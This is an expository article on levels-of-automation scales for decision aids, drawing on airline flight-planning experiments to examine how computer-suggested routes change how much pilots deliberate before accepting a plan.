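# Levels of automation in decision aids and how much people deliberate before accepting a plan

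## Planning with a decision aid: generating options, evaluating them and measuring the effort

A decision aid is a computer system that helps a person choose a plan or action but leaves the choice to the person. Some aids only check a plan the user has made, while others list several plans or propose a single one for the user to accept or reject. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, want to know how this difference affects deliberation. Deliberation here means the alternatives people generate, the information they examine, the reasoning they go through and the time they take before accepting a plan. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from airline flight planning, where crews often have to change a route in the air.

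*Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith, Layton and McCoy, 1990) gives the example of an airliner flying from San Francisco to Detroit whose pilot learns of a line of thunderstorms across the flight path over the Plains states. The main choice is whether to pass north or south of the storms. To judge the northern option, someone has to specify which points the aircraft will fly over, at what altitudes and at what power settings, because fuel use and arrival time depend on these details.

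Option generation is coming up with a northern route and a southern route. Option evaluation is working out how good each one is, based on its fuel use, arrival time and distance from the storms. Acceptance is settling on a route and acting on it.

A computer can take over evaluation and leave the rest alone. The pilot draws a rough line north of the storm, and the program finds waypoints close to that line, picks an altitude profile and calculates the fuel and the arrival time. Smith and colleagues built a testbed on this principle. A computer can also take over generation, by searching the possible routes itself. Dynamic Weather Routes, which McNally, Sheth and colleagues (2013), in *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines*, tried out with an airline, searches in this way continuously for aircraft already in flight. Mixtures are possible too: the pilot sets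 limits on turbulence, say, and the program looks for the shortest route within them. If the computer went on to fly its chosen route without asking, it would have taken over acceptance as well and would no longer be a decision aid. (The ten-level scale in the next section ranks arrangements of this kind.)

Generating a plan and evaluating it overlap in practice. A person who draws a route has to look at the map while drawing, and so does some evaluating along the way. Having the computer generate the route may therefore unintentionally remove some of that evaluation.

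### What a crew has to plan

A route is a series of navigational fixes, or waypoints, joined by jet routes, which Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) call "highways in the sky" in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. Many routes connect any two distant cities, and the crew can choose among many altitude profiles for each route. The number of possible plans is therefore very large, even when only two directions around a storm make sense.

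Altitude matters partly because of wind. In one simulated flight, the tailwind over a long early stretch was 68 knots better at 25,000 feet than at the planned 29,000. Staying low would have saved 400 pounds of fuel but added eight minutes to the flight. The aircraft also gets lighter as it burns fuel, so it can climb to altitudes it couldn't reach earlier.

The weather does not always follow the forecast, so a gap between two storms may close before the aircraft gets there. Turning early usually shortens the detour, but it means relying on a longer-range forecast. Layton and colleagues note that flights rarely follow their initial plan exactly, and that small changes are frequent and major ones are common.

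Three parties share the work. The pilots fly the aircraft and are often the first to notice that the plan no longer fits. The airline's dispatcher, on the ground, supplies the original plan and helps with larger changes such as a new destination. The air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart and approves or refuses the crew's requests. None of them has all the information. Smith, Layton and McCoy point out in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that some information reaches only the crew, such as the view from the cockpit and spoken reports from other aircraft, while a computer can more easily access or process other information.

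There is also no single scale for ranking the options. Safety, fuel, punctuality and comfort conflict, and pilots may weigh them differently from one storm to the next. *Pilot Convective Weather Decision Making* mentions trading comfort for efficiency and the reverse. Researchers therefore often cannot simply mark a pilot's route right or wrong.

### Five crews in a simulator

Before designing their testbed, the researchers wanted to see how crews replan in an existing cockpit. Deb Galdes and Philip Smith had five crews of three fly from San Francisco to Detroit in NASA's moving Boeing 727 simulator, and Smith and colleagues reprint their account. In the script, controllers held the aircraft at 25,000 feet instead of 29,000, the winds fell short of the forecast, thunderstorms blocked the route, and bad weather closed Detroit near the end. Each event was manageable on its own, but together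 they used up the spare fuel.

In addition to ordinary cockpit equipment, the crews had the Flight Plan Advisor, a screen that showed current weather charts and occasionally recommended a new flight plan with a short explanation. An experimenter behind the scenes produced the recommendations. The crews could not question the Advisor or have it work out a route they proposed themselves. The study therefore shows how crews plan with an aid that cannot help them test their own ideas.

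Some crews in the transcripts took the initiative. One crew spotted the storms 54 minutes into the flight, worked out a northern route via Aberdeen and asked for someone to pass the request to the dispatcher. Approval did not come in time. More than an hour later, the same crew asked the controller for a heading around the north side and remarked that an earlier turn would have made far more sense.

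Mostly, though, crews facing turbulence or a headwind looked at the few changes immediately available (another altitude, a lower speed, a small detour), took one that solved that problem, and assumed they could sort out the rest of the flight later. They sometimes asked controllers whether another pilot had already found a way through. Some crews did work out the rest of the route, and some named only a goal, such as a route north of the storm, and left the details to the controller or dispatcher. The researchers often saw a crew find one satisfactory solution and never consider others that might have been better.

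Smith and colleagues argue that patching a plan suits a "friendly" world, in which the aircraft carries reserve fuel and another acceptable change is nearly always available. The habit becomes dangerous when several patches, each sensible on its own, together leave the aircraft short of fuel, or when a crew keeps to its plan while the alternatives disappear one by one.

All five crews started with the same plan and fuel and met the same weather. Three went north of the storms and two went south. When Detroit closed, the Advisor recommended Toledo, but only one crew landed there. Three others disliked Toledo's weather and chose Milwaukee. The fifth headed for Toledo but switched to Milwaukee after controllers put it in a holding pattern.

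Whenever the Advisor offered a new plan, these crews read the brief explanation and then called up the detailed one. Several pilots said they would want to check any recommendation against the raw weather data. All five crews complained that they could not ask the machine "what if" questions, and one pilot recalled telling it, "Speak to me! We need some ideas here." However, the sample was very small, and the crews were flying in front of cameras with a device they knew was experimental, which probably encouraged checking. The study is better evidence of how pilots can work with a recommendation than of how often they would do so on a routine day.

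### Brittleness and the person in the loop

A program that searches thousands of routes could help pilots who patch a route and stop searching early, but it can only take account of what its designers built into it. For example, a route finder that treats a storm forecast as certain will produce a route through a gap that may close. This tendency to fail in situations the designers did not foresee is called brittleness.

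Designers can add checks that make a program withhold its advice in situations it can't handle. Smith and colleagues conclude that these checks make failures rarer but don't eliminate them, since designers who overlooked a situation may well overlook the check for it too.

In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) describe the typical "safety valve" as keeping a person "in the loop", so that human expertise catches the program's errors. This can help because the crew may know things that the program does not, but only if they use that knowledge when the advice is bad. A pilot may not know what the program leaves out, or may know that it ignores uncertainty in the forecast but fail to notice that the uncertainty matters on a particular flight.

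Layton and colleagues think that having people do more of the planning themselves, so that involvement keeps them alert, is too simple as a general rule. People also make errors, and someone who has to draw every route by hand may never find the most efficient one. They recommend that designers ask how a particular design affects a pilot's thinking in a particular kind of situation. Answering that question empirically requires some way to observe deliberation.

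### Ways to measure deliberation

Layton and colleagues gave each of 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a flight-planning aid, which differed in how much of the route-finding the computer did. They recorded which routes each pilot worked out in detail, which displays he opened and what he said while thinking aloud. Those records can be used for several measures, each of which can mislead in a different way.

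The most direct measure is the number of alternatives, here the specific routes that a pilot put on the screen. This count misses any route the pilot considers and rejects without drawing it. One pilot in the experiment, for example, talked about the winds along a southern detour but never drew it. The count can also be too high. A pilot who draws five routes because the first four came out badly has done more work than a pilot who saw a good one at once, but he has not necessarily thought harder about the choice.

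Counting classes of solutions corrects for some of this. A class is a group of routes that share a basic direction, such as all routes north of a storm. Three slightly different northern routes count as three alternatives but one class, while one northern and one southern route count as two alternatives and two classes. The class count is a good measure of whether someone seriously considered the other direction. It misses differences within a class, which can matter a great deal. For example, a route that skirts the storm's northern edge and one that passes well north of it belong to the same class.

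The displays a pilot opens show what information he had in front of him. Layton and colleagues counted how many pilots in each group looked at weather fronts, radar, winds and jet routes. This count does not distinguish a glance from five minutes of study, and it cannot show whether the pilots understood what they saw. Some pilots did not know how to read wind strength or direction from the wind charts.

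Think-aloud reports give the most direct evidence of reasoning, since a pilot may say that the storm could drift further than forecast. In the five-crew study, ordinary cockpit conversation served the same purpose. But people do not say everything they think, and Galdes and Smith expected that their crews had used information they never mentioned. What people do say still needs interpreting. According to Smith and colleagues, one crew seemed to fixate on Toledo and never asked whether it had enough fuel to go elsewhere if Toledo's weather turned bad. Yet the transcript of the only crew that landed at Toledo includes a question about the fuel needed to fly from there to Cleveland. Either the criticism concerns another crew, or the same conversation was interpreted in two different ways.

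Decision time is the easiest measure to take but perhaps the hardest to interpret. The crew that first noticed the storms at 54 minutes asked for its detour 82 minutes later, but spent most of that interval waiting and doing other work. In a laboratory, decision time also includes the time a pilot spends clicking on waypoints, so an aid that draws the route itself will shorten decisions even if the pilot thinks as much as before. An experienced pilot may also decide quickly because he recognizes the situation. Layton and colleagues report no decision times, although the testbed's software, as described in 1990, logged the time of every action.

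None of these measures is the same as the quality of the final choice. Overreliance means accepting an aid's output when one's own knowledge or the available data should lead one to reject it. Whether a decision counts as overreliance therefore depends on the evidence, regardless of how much work went into the decision. The crew that landed at Toledo, as the Advisor had recommended, had considered four alternate airports, and so had two of the crews that chose Milwaukee.

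People can put a good deal of work into a decision and still accept bad advice. They may misread a chart, or they may generate a better plan than the computer's, reject it because of a single flaw, and then accept the computer's plan because it is the only one left. Layton and colleagues saw pilots do this, and they call "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide design. Telling these pilots to trust the computer less might not help, because they need to judge both routes by the same standard.

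## The levels-of-automation scales

Researchers usually compare decision aids by their level of automation, which ranks how much of a function the computer performs, from none to all. The best-known ranking comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. At the time, nobody could build a robot that would do a one-off job on the seabed by itself, so the practical course was to add some computer help and leave the higher-level planning to people. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, describes the scale as a response to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

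### Ten levels

Later writers mostly use the short version, paraphrased below, that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) printed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does before the action happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Narrows the set, chooses and acts |
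| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Takes the suggestion or finds something else, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes in time or lets the action go ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Nothing |
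| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Levels 1 to 4 differ in who generates the options and who narrows them down. By level 4 the computer does both, and the higher levels differ mostly in who has the authority to act and what the computer must report afterwards. A pilot at level 5 could see exactly the same route as a pilot at level 4, but at level 5 pressing "approve" puts the route into effect.

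Changes in authority can still affect deliberation. At level 5, accepting the computer's route may take one button press, while any other route takes several minutes of work. At level 6, a pilot accepts the plan by doing nothing and can think about it only until the time limit runs out. From level 7 upwards, people no longer decide whether to accept the plan, although they can still review what the computer did and perhaps undo it. Decision aids leave the choice to the person, so they sit at level 5 or below. Level 6 is a borderline case because the person can stop the plan but does not have to approve it.

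### One storm at levels 1 to 4

Suppose an airliner is ninety minutes from a line of thunderstorms, and the forecast shows a gap near the middle that may close before the aircraft arrives. Flying through the gap would burn an extra 200 pounds of fuel, compared with 900 for going around the storms to the north and 1,300 for going around to the south. (These figures are invented.)

At level 1 the pilot has his charts and his original flight plan. He has to notice the three ways past the storms, lay out each one he wants to consider and estimate the fuel himself. That is a lot of work, and he may stop after the first acceptable route, as many of the crews in the Boeing 727 simulator did. But he can hardly draw a line through the gap without seeing how close the storms are on either side.

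At level 2 the computer supplies the alternatives. Nobody could read a complete set, so a practical program might show thirty routes, or one from each class of solutions. The southern detour is already on the list, so the pilot examines routes instead of having to think of them. If the list includes fuel figures, he can also see that the more cautious choice, avoiding the gap to the north, uses 700 pounds more fuel than flying through it.

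At level 3 the computer might show only the three cheapest routes. If it treats the forecast as certain, all three may be slight variations on the route through the gap. The pilot then sees only one class of solutions, and the screen doesn't show that a northern route narrowly missed the list. A different program could show the cheapest route in each class: one through the gap, one to the north and one to the south. That program is also at level 3, although it would give the pilot a very different choice.

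At level 4 the pilot sees one complete route through the gap. He can check it against the weather, or he can work out another route himself, as he would at level 1, but with the computer's answer already in front of him. The scale implies that he has less to do than at level 1, but whether he does less has to be tested by experiment. A suspicious pilot might examine the computer's route more closely than he would have examined his own.

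The Flight Plan Advisor in the 727 simulator was a level-4 aid. It would still have been at level 4 if it could have answered the crews' "what if" questions, because none of the ten levels covers evaluating a plan that the person proposes.

### Four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues deal with part of this problem by dividing the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation:

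- Information acquisition is gathering and presenting data, such as radar returns and wind reports.
- Information analysis is drawing conclusions from the data, such as where the storms will be in ninety minutes.
- Decision and action selection is settling on one of the possible actions, here a route.
- Action implementation is carrying it out, for example by entering the new route in the flight computer and flying it.

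The ten levels mostly describe the decision stage. An aid could automate the storm forecast almost completely, leave the choice of route entirely to the pilot and then fly whatever he chose. That aid has no obvious place on the ten-level list, but a designer can describe it easily with four separate ratings. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the division into four stages is a simplification, since people start thinking about what to do before they finish analysing a situation. Slides from NASA reduce the stages to two, "what's going on" and "what do we do".

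To get back to a single ranking, researchers can combine the stages into a degree of automation, in which a later stage or a higher level counts as more automation. This works well when one aid does at least as much as another at every stage, but the ranking is less clear when each aid is ahead at a different stage. For example, if a designer rates each stage from 1 to 10, an aid that calculates the fuel and storm clearance of the pilot's own routes might score 8 for analysis and 1 for decision, while an aid that recommends a route without any figures might score 2 and 4. Their order depends on how much extra weight the later stage gets, which the definition doesn't specify.

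### Choosing a level

Designers can also use the 2000 model as a procedure for choosing levels of automation. They pick a provisional level for each stage, consider how it would affect the people using the system, and revise it if the effects would be bad. The first round of evaluation covers four aspects of human performance.

Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person. Automation often reduces it, but an aid that is awkward to set up or question can increase it. Situation awareness is the person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, and it may suffer when another person or a machine makes the decisions. Complacency is failing to monitor the automation closely enough to catch its errors, and is a particular danger when the person has other duties. Skill loss follows when people stop practising a task they may one day have to do unaided.

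In the second round, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. An unreliable route finder may not reduce workload if the pilot has to check every route. The consequences of an error matter separately, because even a rare error may be unacceptable if it leaves an aircraft short of fuel.

Parasuraman and colleagues use air traffic control as their worked example. They would accept a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information if it proves reliable. For risky decisions, they would go no higher than level 4, where the computer suggests a single option for the controller to carry out.

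That ceiling protects the person's authority to refuse better than it protects deliberation. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as one form of out-of-the-loop work, alongside monitoring an automated system and deciding whether to step in. On their view, a pilot who only accepts or rejects routes has lost much of his involvement in the planning, even though no route takes effect without his approval.

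Deliberation is also missing from the list of criteria. The closest items are situation awareness and complacency, but a pilot could know where the storms are, monitor the computer carefully and still never consider a southern route. A designer who cares about the alternatives people generate would have to add a separate criterion for them.

### Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy

Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided the work differently in their 1999 paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They wanted a scheme that would fit both manual control and mental work, and they were interested in intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. Their four functions are monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Each of the taxonomy's ten levels assigns each function to the human, the computer or both.

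| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
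| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Batch processing resembles the modes on airliners such as the MD-11 in which the pilot sets a speed, heading or altitude and the aircraft then flies it.

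This taxonomy is especially useful for studying deliberation because it has a separate column for generating options. In both decision support and a rigid system, the human selects an option and the computer implements it. A pilot using decision support can add his own route to the computer's list, while a pilot using a rigid system must choose from the routes on it. Level 3 of the older scale covers both arrangements, since "narrows the selection to a few" leaves open whether the person may add another.

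The numbering is harder to defend. A rigid system ranks above blended decision making, yet in a rigid system the human makes the selection alone, and in blended decision making the computer shares it. Moving from level 6 to level 7 takes option generation away from the person and gives selection back. A researcher who found that people deliberated less at level 7 would need to look at the individual columns to work out why. (Endsley and Kaber tried their levels in a simulated control task, which a later section covers with the dispute over such measurements.)

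Endsley's slides for *Situation awareness and the future of automation* still list option generation and decision making separately, alongside monitoring and task execution. She also says the level of automation can change during the work as needed.

### Where an aid that only evaluates belongs

The three schemes differ in how they classify an aid like Smith and colleagues' testbed, in which the computer evaluates routes that the pilot draws, and such an aid doesn't fit very well into any of them.

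Neither level 1 nor level 2 of the ten-level scale fits this case. The pilot generates every option and makes every choice, but level 1 means no assistance, and this computer does a great deal of calculation. Level 2 requires the computer to offer alternatives, and this one offers none. A researcher could assign level 1 based on the decision alone, but that rating would not distinguish this pilot from one working with paper charts.

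With the four stages, the aid rates high on information analysis and low on decision selection. This is the best fit of the three, because predicting how much fuel a route will burn is a kind of analysis. The order of the stages is still a problem, because the pilot has to propose a route before the computer can analyse it, and the result may lead him to propose another. An aid that analyses the weather before the pilot has any route in mind could get the same ratings, even though it wouldn't help him compare two routes of his own.

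In Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, the human clearly does the generating and selecting, so the candidate levels are manual control, action support and batch processing, depending on who enters and flies the chosen route. Evaluation is not among the taxonomy's four functions. It could be counted as part of selecting, with the human and the computer sharing that function, but this would imply that the computer has a say in the choice, which it doesn't. When researchers matched the taxonomy to the MD-11 cockpit, they imagined an expert system that could generate flight plans, evaluate the safety and efficiency of plans (including the pilots' own), and decide on the best one. They evidently needed to list evaluation separately.

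For this reason, a level number alone describes a planning aid poorly. Researchers also need to say whether the person can submit a plan for evaluation and, if so, whether this happens before or after seeing the computer's plan. The order matters for critiquing aids, in which the computer comments on a plan the person has already made.

### Objections to ranking automation

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to modelling human-automation interaction. Kaber wrote the lead article and other specialists replied to it. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber noted existing complaints that designers should not use some of the levels at all, that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question.

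A 2013 report by a working group on flight-deck automation, cited in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describes several airlines whose policies first defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy. The airlines learned from experience that pilots select the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system independently and in different combinations, which don't form a hierarchy. They rewrote their policies so that pilots could use whatever combination suited the situation.

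Supporters of the scales can answer that this is a reason for rating each function separately, as the stage model does. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, his reply to Kaber, that simplifying the degree-of-automation model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of the doubts about its usefulness in design. Jamieson and Skraaning, however, warn that if every system function has its own scale, and the level on each scale changes with circumstances, researchers may end up describing unique arrangements one by one and lose the general predictions that made levels attractive. The central difficulty seems to be that a coarse scale puts quite different aids at the same level, as in the two level-3 programs above, while a very fine one leaves few aids similar enough to compare.

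Advocates of human-centred computing object that a single scale from "manual" to "automatic" makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. The flight-planning testbed supports their objection, since its computer does nearly all the arithmetic and so lets the pilot explore more routes of his own than he could with a chart and a calculator. The objection is strong against the ten-level scale but weaker against the four stages, which let a designer combine high automation of analysis with low automation of decisions.

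The scales also leave out who starts the exchange. A pilot may ask the computer for a route, or the computer may display one as soon as it detects a storm. Both are level 4, but only the pilot who has to ask is sure to have noticed the problem first, and he may already have a route in mind. Kaber (2019) reports a related criticism by Naikar in the slides for *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, which summarize the replies. She contends that levels describe who does each task but not who could do it, so they miss how people and machines exchange tasks as a situation develops. Endsley responds by keeping the level as one variable in a broader model that also covers the interface and how the person interacts with the automation. In that model, designers decide when to automate as well as what and how much.

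Designers using Johnson and colleagues' "co-active design" start from the interaction between people and machines and analyze how each depends on the other to decide what to automate. In the storm example, the pilot depends on the computer for fuel figures, and the computer depends on the pilot for what he can see from the cockpit. Somebody also has to check whether the forecast behind the figures is still current. A designer can't tell from "Level 4" who does this or whether the other party would notice if nobody did it. According to Kaber's summary, Miller similarly argues that cutting a complex interaction into discrete levels can isolate some causes and effects but omits details that a designer needs.

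Some researchers therefore draw the relationships instead of ranking them. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe Team Design Patterns, diagrams of how a team of humans and machines divides and coordinates its responsibilities. A diagram can show, for example, that the pilot proposes a plan, the computer evaluates it and the dispatcher approves it. But a diagram is harder than a scale to turn into an experiment with a "low" and a "high" condition.

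Kaber defends the levels by arguing that they and co-active design suit different stages of a project. He recommends levels at the concept stage, when a designer is listing feasible ways to divide the work and projecting their consequences, and co-active design later, for detailed design and prototype tests. This division is reasonable, but it gives the levels a modest role. A team could use the scale to recognise that an aid might either evaluate routes or recommend them, but would need other methods to decide which it should do.

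Some engineers may not find the scales useful even in that role. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at Schlumberger, reviewed the Sheridan and Verplank scale and the Endsley and Kaber taxonomy. His technical section had considered levels of automation over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Chapman called it an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This account covers one room of specialists and comes from two critics of the scales, so it is weak evidence about engineers in general.

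Sheridan answers such complaints in his book by saying that the 1978 paper was never intended to guide design. In the special issue he went further and suggested that a science of dividing work between humans and automation may be unattainable, leaving designers to rely mostly on experience, art, and trial and error. Kaber is more hopeful. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he finds levels handy, would rather make them more detailed, and thinks researchers should hesitate to drop them without a replacement. He also cites the car industry's adoption of a levels scheme for automated driving as evidence of their value. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the driving scheme excludes features such as automatic emergency braking, and that the lack of a better theory doesn't justify keeping one that fails.

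Sheridan's defence is sound for the scale as a vocabulary, which can be useful without being a guide to what to build, but it does not cover the scale's later uses. Once Parasuraman and colleagues offered levels and stages as a basis for deciding what to automate, it became fair to ask whether the levels predict how people behave.

In Kaber's summary, Kirlik replies that designers need to account for the ways people adapt to a system, including satisficing (taking the first option that is good enough). This problem would remain even with a perfect scale. For example, a pilot with a level-2 aid may learn that the top route on the list is usually fine and stop reading the others. The program then works as a level-4 aid for that pilot, although it still offers thirty routes.

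## The flight-planning experiment where the computer's suggestion was sound

A designer who knows that an aid is at level 4 still does not know whether pilots will think less when they use it. Layton and colleagues tested this fairly directly in an experiment with 30 airline pilots, published in 1994, because all three versions of their aid offered the same maps, weather data and fuel calculations.

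Each pilot worked through four cases. In Cases 1, 2 and 4 the computer's route was a reasonable one, so these cases show how a suggestion changes deliberation when accepting it does no harm. (The next section covers Case 3, where the suggestion was poor, and a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*.)

### The Flight Planning Testbed

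The testbed ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens. The left screen showed a map of the continental United States with the aircraft's position and up to four routes. The pilot could zoom in on any part of the map and overlay weather fronts, clouds, radar returns, winds, and the network of waypoints and jet routes. He could view the current weather or the forecast for an hour later, and switching to the forecast also moved the aircraft to where it would be by then.

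The right screen showed a flight log, laid out like a spreadsheet with a column for each leg of a route. It gave the time and remaining fuel at each waypoint, and one word for the worst turbulence on each leg. Clicking that word brought up the pilot reports it was based on. The bottom of the screen listed the arrival time, time in the air, fuel left on landing, and total distance for every route drawn so far, so pilots could compare them.

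The program modelled the fuel consumption and speeds of a Boeing 757. For any route, it picked the altitudes that would burn the least fuel in the forecast winds, and the pilot could override its choices. Smith and colleagues wrote in a December 1991 progress report that the team designed the screens carefully because a clumsy interface could have hidden the effects they wanted to study.

### Three versions and their place on the scale

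In the sketching version, the pilot drew every route himself by displaying the jet routes and clicking on each waypoint he wanted to fly over. The computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel. The program rejected any leg that did not follow a jet route, which was slightly restrictive because real crews can ask a controller for a direct heading. Clicking each waypoint was also more work than using the team's earlier design, where the pilot drew a rough line and the program found waypoints close to it, and this extra work mattered in Case 1.

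The constraints version kept the sketching tool and added a route finder. The pilot set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the computer searched for the shortest route within those limits. If it found none, it reported that. The researchers expected this to let pilots direct the search in general terms without hunting through the waypoints.

The automatic version had both of these tools and also suggested a route, without being asked, as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. Its default limits were no turbulence, no precipitation and the original destination. In the experiment, the suggestion was already on the map when the case began. The experimenter also read out two extra sentences, telling the pilot that the computer had suggested the orange route as an alternative to the original green one, and that he could accept either plan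 or develop his own. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing the suggested route from the effect of hearing it presented as one of two plans on offer.

Layton and colleagues describe the versions as differing in the level and timing of the computer's support, but they do not rate them on the ten-level scale. None would go above level 4, since the pilot always chooses the route and the computer never carries it out. The sketching version falls between levels 1 and 2, as does any aid that only evaluates plans. The constraints version is at level 4 whenever the pilot uses the route finder, because the computer then suggests one route. A pilot who runs it several times with different limits gets a short list, which looks more like level 3, although he compiled it himself. The automatic version is at level 4 from the start.

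The scale therefore gives the same number to two versions that the researchers deliberately made different, because it leaves out whether the pilot requested the suggestion. Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy doesn't separate them either, because both the pilot and the computer generate options in each version. Yet a pilot who requests a route must first decide how much turbulence and rain to accept. In normal flying he would also have to notice the storm, but the instructions for Cases 1, 2 and 4 mentioned the thunderstorms to everyone, which mostly removed that difference.

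A program can also offer a suggestion unasked after the pilot has started his own plan. Smith and colleagues had described this arrangement for an earlier prototype. If the pilot sketched a route south of a storm, the program would infer that he wanted to avoid the weather, search for other ways to do so, and display any promising one. None of the three versions in the experiment worked this way, so the experiment compares suggestions given on request with suggestions given before the pilot has done anything.

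### The pilots and the procedure

The pilots were male volunteers from eight major airlines who had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, gives a range of 1,200 to 28,000 hours. The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each version. Each session took three hours, about half of it training. The researchers saw no apparent relationship between a pilot's performance and his experience with aircraft or computers.

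The pilots all worked through the four cases in the same order, thinking aloud while the researchers videotaped them. After the last case, the researchers asked each pilot to evaluate the full range of possible solutions, including any he had not explored.

The fixed order makes it easy to compare the three versions within a case, but harder to compare one case with another. Pilots with the automatic version had already dealt with the poor suggestion in Case 3 when they reached Case 4. If this made some of them more suspicious, their behaviour in Case 4 would not be typical of pilots who had seen only good suggestions.

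The researchers predicted that pilots with the automatic version would explore fewer alternatives in detail, and think less about the uncertainty of the weather forecast, than pilots with the sketching version. They also expected that pilots sketching routes by hand could easily miss the most efficient one because there were so many possibilities.

The table gives the main results as the number of pilots out of ten for each version. A pilot counted as exploring a route in detail if his screen showed an actual flight plan for it.

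| | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | | | |
| Chose the route the computer would suggest | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Explored more than one class of solutions | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Explored more than one specific route | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Case 2** | | | |
| Chose to go north, as the computer would suggest | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Explored both north and south | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Explored more than one specific route | 8 | 6 | 5 |
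| **Case 4** | | | |
| Chose to go north, as the computer would suggest | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Explored more than one class of solutions | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Case 1: a storm with an obvious way round

In Case 1 the aircraft was five minutes out of Portland on its way to Northbrook, near Chicago. The dispatcher had planned a southerly route to avoid a front, but the front had also moved south and produced a line of thunderstorms. The storm tops were at 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. There was a gap between two storm cells, but it was forecast to close, so the pilot had to go around the storms.

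All thirty pilots went north, unsurprisingly, since a northern route was more direct than the dispatcher's planned route. They differed in how close to the storm they flew. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraints version and nine of the ten with the automatic version took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm's northern side. Only two of the sketching pilots arrived at that route on their own, and six chose a path further north.

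The sketching pilots also explored more. Four of them worked out both a northern and a southern route, which nobody in the other two groups did. The researchers report that this difference is significant at the 0.01 level on a chi-square test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such uneven counts. That test is only approximate when the counts are this small. An exact calculation gives about 0.02, which is still fairly good evidence.

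One of the sketching pilots looked at the radar and the fronts and decided he would have to go north or south around the storm. He drew a northern route and found that it saved time and fuel compared with the original. Then he drew a southern one. As he drew it, he remarked that the storm might move further south than forecast, and he shifted his route to allow for that. When the computer's totals showed that the southern route was much longer, he chose the northern one.

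One pilot using the constraints version looked at the radar and knew at once that he wanted to go north. He asked the computer for a route with no more than light turbulence and light precipitation, and he described the result as "about what I would have in mind". He checked the route for turbulence and rain, noted that it was shorter than the original, and accepted it. He had the general idea of going north before the computer generated a detailed route.

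A pilot with the automatic version first compared the fuel and time of the suggested route with those of the original. He looked at the radar and the winds, decided that the suggestion was better and said he couldn't see any better way to plan it. Layton and colleagues say that he considered a southern detour in the abstract, because he talked about the tailwinds there. But the longer report quotes him saying the winds were better on "the southerly [original] route", so he may only have been comparing the two routes already on the map.

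Whether the pilot had requested the suggestion made hardly any difference in this case. The constraints and automatic groups had identical counts for the final route and for both measures of exploration. Drawing the route set the sketching pilots apart from both groups. The scale doesn't specify who starts the exchange, but Case 1 provides no evidence that this omission is a serious fault.

However, exploring only one class of solutions was not necessarily careless here, because north was clearly the better direction and six of the ten sketching pilots didn't work out a southern route either. The more interesting result is that so many of the sketching pilots kept further from the storm.

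### How drawing a route raised doubts about the forecast

Layton and colleagues explain the wider margin by following what a sketching pilot had to do on the screen.

He had to build his route one leg at a time. At the waypoint DPR (Dupree, South Dakota), he was past the western end of the storm and had to choose the next leg. He could continue along the north side of the storm to RWF (Redwood Falls, Minnesota) or start turning south towards the destination by way of FSD (Sioux Falls).

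To make that choice, he zoomed in on the area around DPR and saw that the leg to FSD passed close to where the storm was supposed to be in an hour. Because he was looking at the map to choose this leg, he naturally asked what would happen if the forecast were wrong and the storm moved further north or east, and he then chose RWF.

The think-aloud records support this account. The sketching pilots who stayed further north talked about the storm moving north and new thunderstorms starting to "pop up", and one wanted to see how much further north he could go.

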